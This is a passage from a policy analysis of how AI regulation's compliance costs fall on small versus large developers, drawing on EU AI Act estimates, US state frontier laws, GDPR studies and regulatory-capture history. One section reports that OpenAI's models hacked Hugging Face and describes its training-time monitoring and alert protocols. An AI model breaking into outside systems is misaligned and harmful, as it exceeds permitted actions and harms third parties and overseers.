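The 17% figure is based on a hypothetical average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. The researchers estimated how many minutes developers would spend on each task created by five proposed requirements, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. The total was 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, data and security tests raised the cost to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

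Most of the experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. But the 17% estimate is for a company that does none of this work already. After allowing for existing practice, the researchers expected the figure to fall to 11% by 2025.

The €400,000 figure comes mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device and has no quality management system. He estimated that setting up the system and getting the product certified would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and that maintaining compliance would cost another €71,400 a year, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. Six of the 11 workshop participants who responded found his estimates the most realistic.

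Neither figure describes a general-purpose model. Both concern high-risk systems, meaning AI for particular sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets into a school.

Mueller made the figures famous in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He wrote that a typical small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face up to €400,000 in costs. CEPS called his estimates "grossly exaggerated" in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI, and only to companies that met none of the requirements already.

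CEPS also suggested that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding €330,000 and €71,400 himself. This complaint is weaker, because the study gives the same total. The better objection is that, according to Tech Monitor, Mueller's report applied the figure to small businesses, defined as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study gives a lower range, €216,000 to €319,000, for a company with 50 employees.

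The two sides also disagreed about whether the quality management system should be counted as a cost. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it "misleading" to include one, because most companies that make AI systems already have it. That may be true of established companies, but a new company has to build its system from scratch, and new companies' costs matter most for assessing incumbent advantage.

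People have cited these numbers for years. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would cut an average small company's profits by 40%, assuming €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. His arithmetic is right for the first year, but the €71,400 due in later years would cut profits by only about 7%. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats both figures, as does *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), which cites CEPS's rebuttal as its source for the 17%. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts initial costs higher, at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50.

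The Future Society's low estimate draws on the same research. Its flat figure of €360,000 combines about €330,000 for a quality management system with up to €30,000 for documentation. The high and low estimates therefore both rely partly on what one medical-device expert said about a company of 100 people.

The study is more useful for showing how costs vary with size. It assumes that half of each of most set-up costs is fixed and half grows with the number of employees. Under this formula, a company with ten employees would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, or roughly €18,000 to €25,000 per employee, while a company with 100 would pay €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. Because the split is an assumption, these figures illustrate the disadvantage of being small but don't measure it.

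The researchers also left out the cost of entering the market late because of the wait for certification, though they called it a major cost. An API-first stage would impose a similar cost on open-weight developers.

### Estimating the hours

American agencies often estimate the cost of a rule by starting with the hours a company will spend following it. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025), a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, compared official estimates with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. He asked the models to act as compliance officers and estimate the work three rules would require. Two were California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions. The third was a proposed federal rule from the Biden administration that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department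 every quarter.

| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (range for both) | 400–580 (range for both) |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concludes that officials probably underestimate the burden. The table only partly supports this, since ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was lower than the official one, and Claude's was four times as high as ChatGPT's. The models also relied on their training text and had no records of how long any company took to comply. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and uses the models' answers as a rough check.

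His criticism of the official method is stronger. Agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely check the estimate after a rule takes effect. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The cost of compliance also depends on the hourly rate. California's economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768, assuming companies would use their own staff. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the same work would cost $17,760. A small company could therefore pay more than twice as much as a large one for the same task, and from a smaller budget.

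The sums are tiny for a frontier developer. At California's rate, the models' estimates for the federal rule range from $16,000 to $64,000 in the first year. The highest estimate Rinehart reports came from the head of a payments company, who thought developers might have to spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The laws place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits.

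Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the duties in the first two states. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased model weights. It must follow this framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. In California, it must also send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models.

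The revenue exemption that Amodei cites frees smaller frontier developers from only some of the rules. They must still publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. California's civil penalties, however, apply only to large developers.

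| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Payments to the regulator | None | A share of the programme's running costs | Fees and assessments |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

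New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, but California does not. This difference could affect a university group that trains a very large model on public computers.

Much of the compliance work should carry over from one state to the next. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its law largely on those of California and New York, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to consider how to combine their compliance programmes. Gluck writes that neither California nor New York requires particular tests. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly may therefore pay for little more than lawyers and paperwork.

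The Illinois audit is the largest new expense. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent auditor must check a large developer's compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. No developer has had to buy one of these audits yet, so they have no established price. Prices for dangerous-capability evaluations are also hard to find, and The Future Society warned in 2023 that academics and non-profits did most of this work at rates that did not reflect a mature market.

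If three auditors work for 60 days each at The Future Society's figure of $3,000 a day, the audit costs roughly $540,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company it covers. Even if the true price were ten times higher, the audit would cost about 1% of that company's revenue, so it is unlikely to drive any company out of the market.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the "moat"

Securing a dangerous model can cost much more than documenting it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that stronger security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had tightened its safeguards after its models hacked Hugging Face and it saw early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

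OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though the figure varies widely. It did not give a total cost in dollars.

Three days after that post, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during development and strengthen their cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. Kimura said such requirements could form a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would have to pay for staff, technology, policies and review committees. He added that the protections might also be necessary.

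OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It told California's governor, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

Kimura's argument fits some of these costs better than others. A 20% monitoring overhead grows with the amount of computing, so a developer that spends $1 million on computing would pay $200,000 and one that spends $1 billion would pay $200 million. Because both pay the same share, the overhead is expensive but gives incumbents little protection from smaller competitors.

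OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A small developer held to the same standard would need someone available at all hours. Five people at $200,000 each, as assumed earlier for a hosted model, would cost $1 million a year, however few alerts came in.

OpenAI's experience is also weak evidence of what an ordinary small developer would pay, because the company was securing a model that might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A weaker model would not need the same precautions. If California added the new duties only for large developers, startups would be exempt, and incumbents would gain an advantage over them only if the state later extended the duties to smaller companies.

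### The same $2 million for three developers

A simple formula shows how a fixed cost affects developers of different sizes:

burden = fixed cost / budget

Suppose that evaluations, audits, legal advice and documentation cost every developer $2 million a year. This is a plausible high figure for a developer releasing one large model a year, because The Future Society's estimate for a 10^26 FLOP model plus the hypothetical Illinois audit comes to about $2.1 million.

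| Yearly budget | Burden of a $2 million duty | Fixed cost that would keep the burden at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | $100,000 |
| $100 million | 2% | $2 million |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | $100 million |

The largest developer spends $2 million in under four hours, while the same sum would cover ten engineers for a year at the smallest. To keep the smallest developer's burden at 2%, complying with the whole duty could cost at most $100,000, which would buy about 33 days of an outside evaluator's time at The Future Society's rate.

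However, neither the developer with $5 million nor the one with $100 million could train a model that the three state laws cover, because the 10^26 FLOP needed to reach the coverage threshold costs $190 million. For any developer that trains such a model from scratch, a $2 million duty adds about 1% to the cost of the final training run, and a smaller percentage to its total spending. The critics' claim about fixed costs is therefore weak against today's state laws, because the threshold excludes almost every developer that the costs would heavily burden.

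That protection will weaken as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the added models will presumably come from developers with smaller budgets.

The 10^26 total includes fine-tuning and other later modifications as well as the original training. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's very large open-weight model may therefore have to pay a lawyer to tell it whether it has become a frontier developer, even if the answer turns out to be no.

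The formula also can't predict how a developer will respond. A company with loyal customers can raise its prices to cover a 2% burden, but a non-profit that gives its model away has no customers to charge. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that adding up compliance costs is only a first step, because the total doesn't show whether small companies suffer disproportionately or whether consumers end up paying. Researchers can learn more by studying what companies do after a law takes effect, as they have with Europe's privacy rules.

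These estimates all cover testing, documentation, security or disclosure, and none measures the cost of an API-first mandate. Such a mandate would probably require some of the same work. Adding The Future Society's $890,000 for a 10^24 model to the $300,000 to $750,000 for a minimal six-month service gives roughly $1.2 million to $1.6 million. That would be 24% to 33% of a $5 million budget but less than 2% of a $100 million one.

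Even this total leaves out the loss from delaying the release of the weights. Users would bear much of that loss, so it would not appear in the developer's compliance budget.

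## What regulation did to small firms in other industries

The cost estimates for AI rules are forecasts, but in other industries economists have observed what happened to small firms after a rule took effect. Dickinson argues that laws aimed at new technologies have tended to entrench incumbents since the printing press. The evidence partly supports him. Several rules shifted business towards large firms, but often briefly or by small amounts, and a few did the opposite.

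The best-studied recent case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect, store and share personal data. The EU passed it in 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The GDPR doesn't make companies wait before launching a product, so it is better evidence about compliance costs than about an API-first stage.

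### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to about 12.5.

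The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each vendor's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. The score rose 17% for all vendors together, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436.

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6%, so the law helped Google and Facebook but not larger vendors in general.

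Websites, rather than their visitors, made these choices. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without tools for asking visitors' consent. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have thought large vendors offered better products or were legally safer. So a big firm can gain from a rule even if it complies no more cheaply than its rivals, because customers worried about legal risk prefer a familiar vendor. Something similar could happen in AI if a law made businesses liable for their choice of model or inference host.

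By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and overall concentration had returned to their old levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have relaxed their compliance once they saw little risk. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, so even at its old level it could have been lower than it would have been without the regulation. The first-week figures are more reliable evidence of the regulation's effect, because little else could have changed so quickly.

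The GDPR also created work for new companies. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) finds that fewer than 20 firms offered consent management software before the law, one of which, Iubenda, served more than 40% of the websites using it. Cookiebot and OneTrust then entered the market and quickly eroded Iubenda's lead. Johnson and colleagues' data show concentration among privacy vendors up by 56% by the end of 2018, but their classification predates the law and leaves out the new entrants, so it can't show their effect on the market.

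The GDPR had less visible effect on tracking companies in mobile apps. Kollnig and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, found no sign that it had changed the distribution of trackers, and the market still appeared highly concentrated. They suggest that some small trackers can compete with the leaders partly because regulators and the public scrutinize them less. Weak enforcement can help small firms, but in this case it also undermines the privacy that the law was meant to protect.

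### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues argue that the new apps that were never released matter more than the existing apps that left the market. The developer of an existing app knows how many people use it and will withdraw it if it isn't worth the cost of compliance, so the apps that left had few users. Nobody knows in advance whether a new app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, so the fall in entry removed future successes along with failures. Using a model of the market,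 they estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

Kollnig and Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused the loss of apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was getting better at detecting copies and low-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much the same as before. Europe also supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of the world's apps.

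This objection is strong for the figure on apps that left, but weaker for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. On both stores the fall began before May 2018, possibly because developers were preparing for the law or because something else was discouraging them.

Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and their results suggest a real but smaller effect. One in seven developers had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, but it covered a country where the law applied in full.

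### Profits and production costs

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies outside the EU that sold more to European consumers with those that sold less. Among technology firms, the more exposed companies' profits fell by 2.1%, while their sales did not change. One-off expenses and wage bills rose but ordinary operating costs did not, which is consistent with firms buying new systems and hiring data protection staff. From 2019 the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant.

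Small firms lost more when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales. They warn that their data over-represent large firms and that they can't be sure the GDPR caused the fall in profits.

People still quote much higher figures from earlier versions of this research. The Living Library's *The GDPR effect* says profits fell by an average of 8% across all companies selling to the EU, and Tech Monitor reported falls of about 12% for small IT firms and 4.6% for large ones. The published paper finds no significant average effect across all the industries it covers.

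*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones, leaving out multinationals. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored an estimated 26% less data and did an estimated 15% less computing than they would have without it. Both gaps had widened over the two years.

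They estimate from these choices that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22% on average. The increase was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth, which is the clearest evidence that the law burdened small companies more.

However, data is a small share of most firms' costs. For a software company, the GDPR raised the combined cost of data and computing by about 5.3%, and those two inputs made up about 12% of total costs, so production costs rose by about 0.6%. In manufacturing, the increase was less than 0.1%. If small and large software firms use data in the same proportions, the gap between their cost increases is roughly 0.4% of production costs.

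That is a modest handicap, but the estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as setting up a compliance system. Critics of AI rules expect small firms to suffer most from those costs.

| Study | Main effect | Did it last? | Did small firms do worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Vendor concentration up 17% | Gone by the end of 2018, except in advertising | Google and Facebook gained share |
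| Janßen and colleagues | A third of apps left; new apps down 47% | Entry was still about half its old level in late 2018 | Counts apps, not companies |
| Frey and Presidente | Technology firms' profits down 2.1% | Not significant from 2019 | Yes by employees or assets, no by sales |
| Demirer and colleagues | Data storage down 26%; production costs up 0.1% to 0.6% | Storage gap grew for two years | Yes: data costs rose twice as much |

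The loss of a third of apps has the weakest link to the law of any effect in the table. The most durable effect is on data storage, where behaviour changed a lot but the cost to firms was small. Together, these studies make it likely that the GDPR gave large firms some advantage, but they don't show that it drove many small firms out of business.

### Approval before sale

Drug approval is a closer comparison with an API-first stage, because a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asks whether large firms might get better treatment from such a regulator even if they have no influence over it. His answer is yes. In his mathematical model, patients differ in how well they are organised, but drug companies exert no political pressure at all. It works roughly as follows:

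1. A company submits a product, and the agency doesn't know how safe it is. Approving a dangerous product would harm people and damage the agency's reputation, and the decision is hard to reverse.
2. While the agency waits, it gathers evidence. Each good result makes it more confident.
3. Waiting has a cost, because patients want the product and complain about delay. The agency approves when further evidence is no longer worth that cost.
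4. The agency learns about companies as well as products. A company with many past submissions is better known to it, so the agency may need less new evidence before approving the next one.

An invented example shows how much the last step can matter. Two AI developers each want to publish a model's weights, and both models are in fact safe. The regulator will approve a release once it is 95% sure the model is safe. It knows one developer well and starts out 90% sure that developer's model is safe. It has never dealt with the other developer and starts out 60% sure.

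Suppose a dangerous model would show a problem in one month out of three, while a safe one never would. Each month without a problem then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.5. Both developers need odds of 19 to 1. The familiar developer starts at 9 to 1 and passes that threshold after two months, while the newcomer starts at 1.5 to 1 and needs seven.

Carpenter's point is that shorter waits for established companies are not, by themselves, evidence of capture. In this example, nobody has lobbied or taken a bribe and the regulator holds both models to the same standard, yet someone who looked only at the waiting times might well accuse it of favouring the established company.

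Approving models faster for developers with good records serves the public if those developers make safer models. But a newcomer can only build a record by getting models through the process, and a seven-month wait slows that down.

The effect of an API-first law depends on how the API stage ends. A fixed 60-day stage would delay a familiar developer and a newcomer equally. If the stage ended only when the regulator was satisfied, the newcomer would wait five months longer. Familiar developers would probably include companies that already have testing agreements with CAISI, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

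Carpenter's model also predicts that the first drug for a disease will be approved faster than later ones, because patients with no treatment press hardest for approval. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found the opposite for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device of its kind spent about 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than those that followed. She estimated that a delay this long added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

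Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval times fell substantially once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Pioneers seem to have waited partly because the agency hadn't yet decided what evidence to ask for, and later applicants benefited once it had. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they were least able to bear the delay.

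AI seems more likely to follow the pattern for devices. The regulator would have no settled test for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous skill, and there would be no equivalent of patient groups pressing for the model's release. The first developer to submit such a model would face the delay, and that could be a large company such as Meta. A small developer that submitted one later might get through review more easily, provided the regulator had published its test by then.

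### Why medium-sized firms can pay the most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the burden of regulation does not shrink steadily as firms grow. They estimated how much employers spent on staff who deal with government rules, using detailed data on jobs in American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation.

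On average, this work took up about 1.3% of a firm's wages. The share rose with workplace size up to around 500 employees, then fell. One likely reason is that many American employment laws exempt the smallest firms. The largest firms can also spread the work of a compliance department over more employees than mid-sized firms can.

The study counts only a firm's own staff and omits payments to outside lawyers and consultants. Small firms may rely more on this outside help, so the study probably understates their burden. Even so, its findings support the AI Frontiers essay's warning about a "regulatory cliff" for companies that outgrow an exemption.

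### Two accusations of capture

Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited a book on capture. According to Wallach's review of it, they complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove it. Two well-known American cases illustrate how difficult capture is to prove.

US airline regulation clearly favored incumbents. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled interstate fares and routes from 1938 until Congress began deregulating airlines in 1978. It admitted no new major airline in that time, and between 1950 and 1974 it rejected all 79 companies that applied to start scheduled domestic services. Airlines that flew only within California were outside its control and charged around half as much as regulated airlines for flights of similar length. The industry's trade association had lobbied for the 1938 law.

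The evidence of capture is more mixed. The protected airlines did not earn especially high profits, because they competed by offering more flights and better service, and their employees won high wages. The board also used profitable routes to subsidise flights to small towns, which Congress wanted. In the late 1970s, under the economist Alfred Kahn, the board itself began to open the market over the objections of most large airlines, which an agency that served only the industry would not have done.

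Still, passengers overpaid for decades, and the board kept out every new competitor without showing that the newcomers were unsafe. Most of its history seems to fit the broad sense of capture. The board's power to decide whether the market needed another airline caused much of this harm. An API-first law would not necessarily give a regulator that kind of power, since the regulator could test whether a model is dangerous without considering whether the public already has enough models.

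In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes smoked in the United States, supported the law. Its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They argued that limits on advertising would make it hard to win customers from the leading brand, and that new products would need the FDA's permission while most existing ones could stay on sale.

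But large public health groups, including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, supported the law too. The law charges each company fees in proportion to its market share, so Philip Morris pays the most. *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) reports, from the company's internal documents, that Philip Morris also hoped regulation would improve its reputation and its position in lawsuits, benefits that didn't depend on hurting its competitors.

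The history of e-cigarettes suggests that the approval requirement mattered more than which companies had supported or opposed the 2009 law. The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 but put off enforcing the approval requirement, and a young company, Juul, took most of the market. Altria, which owns Philip Morris, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul in 2018 and lost nearly all of that money. When the FDA later reviewed applications, it rejected a huge number of products, many of them from small companies. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in 2021, came from R.J. Reynolds, whose parent company had opposed the law.

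The approval process therefore seems to have favoured large firms, which could afford the studies it required. But Philip Morris, which had lobbied for the process, was not the first to benefit, so its support in 2009 was a poor guide to who would gain. Likewise, knowing which AI companies support a bill is not enough to predict who would gain from it, because that also depends on which companies could pass its tests.

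### Rules that helped new competitors

Some regulation makes it easier to enter a market. The actual approval process for generic drugs did so, unlike the one the Washington Examiner's piece on Anthropic imagined, which brand-name drug companies would design. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a modern drug in the United States often had to repeat expensive trials that the original maker had already done. The Hatch-Waxman Act let it rely on those trials and show only that its version delivered the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. Generics grew from about 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 to around 90% today.

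The original manufacturers got concessions in return, including longer patents to make up for time spent in review. They also found ways around the law, such as paying generic companies to delay their products, a practice the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could break competition law. Incumbents influenced the system, but new competitors still gained far more than they would have without it.

Telephone regulators helped entrants by requiring number portability, which lets customers keep their number when they change providers. Before 1993, an American business that left its phone company lost the toll-free number it had advertised. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (Viard, 2007) found that AT&T and MCI lowered their prices for toll-free services after the rule took effect.

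Both rules ended the incumbent's exclusive control, over trial data in one case and the customer's phone number in the other. An API-first stage instead temporarily stops challengers from giving their product away. A rule closer to the generic drug law would let a small developer reuse the safety tests of the open-weight model it had built on.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The most important difference is the number of companies. Johnson and colleagues studied a market with hundreds of vendors, where the loss of one would hardly matter. Khan counts only about five frontier AI developers. Five equal firms would score 2,000 on the concentration scale. If one left and the other four shared its customers equally, the score would rise to 2,500. That 500-point increase is 20 times the rise that followed the GDPR. In such a market, a small average burden is weak evidence of how regulation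 would affect concentration, because the effect depends on whether one particular company stays.

AI models also lose their value much faster than drugs or devices do. A pioneering device maker that waits an extra 7.2 months can still expect to sell its product for years. If an AI model's value fell as quickly as the price of equivalent AI work, the same wait would use up 79% of the model's lifetime value. If the value only halved each year, the wait would still use up 34%. Users could still reach the model through its API, so the actual loss would be smaller, but it would probably be far above the 7% of development costs that Stern calculated for devices. Some effects of the GDPR faded within about a year, but this is not very reassuring, since a year can be longer than an AI model's competitive life.

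The harm from delay is harder to see when a product can be copied for free. The maker of a late device loses sales, and the loss appears in its accounts. When free model weights arrive late, users bear much of the loss, which a study of profits like Frey and Presidente's would miss. Janßen and colleagues try to estimate what users lose when products never appear. Their approach would suit open-weight models better, though the dispute over Google's clean-up shows how hard it is to get right.

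The benefits of regulation differ too. A dangerous drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and the FDA can have it taken off the market, whereas a dangerous open-weight model could harm people who have never used it and can't be withdrawn after release. This strengthens the argument for checking models before release, and none of the studies of competition weakens it. Frey and Presidente, Janßen and colleagues, and Demirer and colleagues all say that their estimates leave out the value of any privacy gained from the GDPR.

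Irreversibility might also lead the regulator in the earlier example to insist on being 99% sure before letting anyone publish weights. The familiar developer would then wait six months instead of two, and the newcomer 11 instead of seven. The gap between them would still be five months, but both would fall further behind closed developers.

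## What AI companies have asked governments to require, 2019 to 2026

Critics who suspect regulatory capture often point to the rules that AI companies request. Most of these requests are public, in testimony, letters and policy papers. Since 2019 the companies have asked for monitoring, licences, audits and compulsory tests, but none of their main proposals would require a developer to offer a model through an API for a period before publishing its weights.

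### From monitoring to licensing

*Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, suggested that governments do more to monitor AI's effects on society and measure AI's progress. This early proposal would have required nothing of developers.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. He said the rules should not slow down small startups or open-source projects. The following week, he and two colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that open-source projects below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits.

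The agency would have had good reason to refuse a licence to an open developer above the threshold, because revoking the licence later would not recall weights the developer had already published.

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI* (2023) nine days after Altman's testimony. Like Altman, the company wanted a new agency to license highly capable models. Developers would have to notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and test their models extensively before release. Microsoft also proposed a second licence for operators of data centres that test or run such models, with conditions on physical security and cybersecurity.

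The data-centre licence would have affected open-weight models most. If only licensed centres could run a model, a university that downloaded the weights could not legally use them on its own machines. Read literally, the proposal goes further than an API-first stage, because Microsoft did not suggest the restriction would end. Microsoft already ran large, secure data centres and would presumably have qualified easily.

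### SB 1047 and the retreat from licensing

In 2024 the companies had to respond to a bill, California's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, so it left out almost every startup. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified copies of their models, but not to get a licence.

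OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that SB 1047 could drive engineers out of the state. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Microsoft and Nvidia were less prominent in the dispute.

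Anthropic first asked Wiener to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before harm occurred. After legislators accepted many of the company's changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

Meta's argument served its business, since Meta published the Llama models, but it was also a fair criticism of duties that no open developer could perform. OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain, because SB 1047 was milder than the licensing Altman had proposed in his testimony a year earlier. OpenAI's preference for a federal law could be the reason. But in May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, which was close to the opposite of his 2023 position.

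Three months later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a similar framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it was already working with CAISI, so under this proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new. Meta had publicly refused to sign the code in July, so it would have had to sign a federal agreement or follow the state's rules.

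Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies can bear more easily. He did not define "smaller" or mention open weights. The exemption would presumably have helped a small open-weight developer as much as a small closed one.

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the disclosure bill that followed SB 1047. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* notes that two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

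### The frameworks of summer 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic published its framework on 10 June. Hassabis published his plan for a standards body in July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before release | The developer, with regular reviews by an independent evaluator | An industry-funded body, up to 30 days before release |
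| Power to block | No | Yes, under several possible designs | Yes, once testing becomes compulsory |
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models | Large developers, by training compute and by revenue or spending | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores |
| Open weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The same process for open and closed models |

None of the three would require developers to release models through an API first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could still favour hosted models by counting the safeguards that come with hosting, but neither company says it wants that result.

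Anthropic has proposed giving an agency a power to block deployment that would work differently from a licence. A developer would publish test results when it released a significantly more capable model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. An outside evaluator would review the latest report. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek fines, forbid the developer to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict access to a model already in use.

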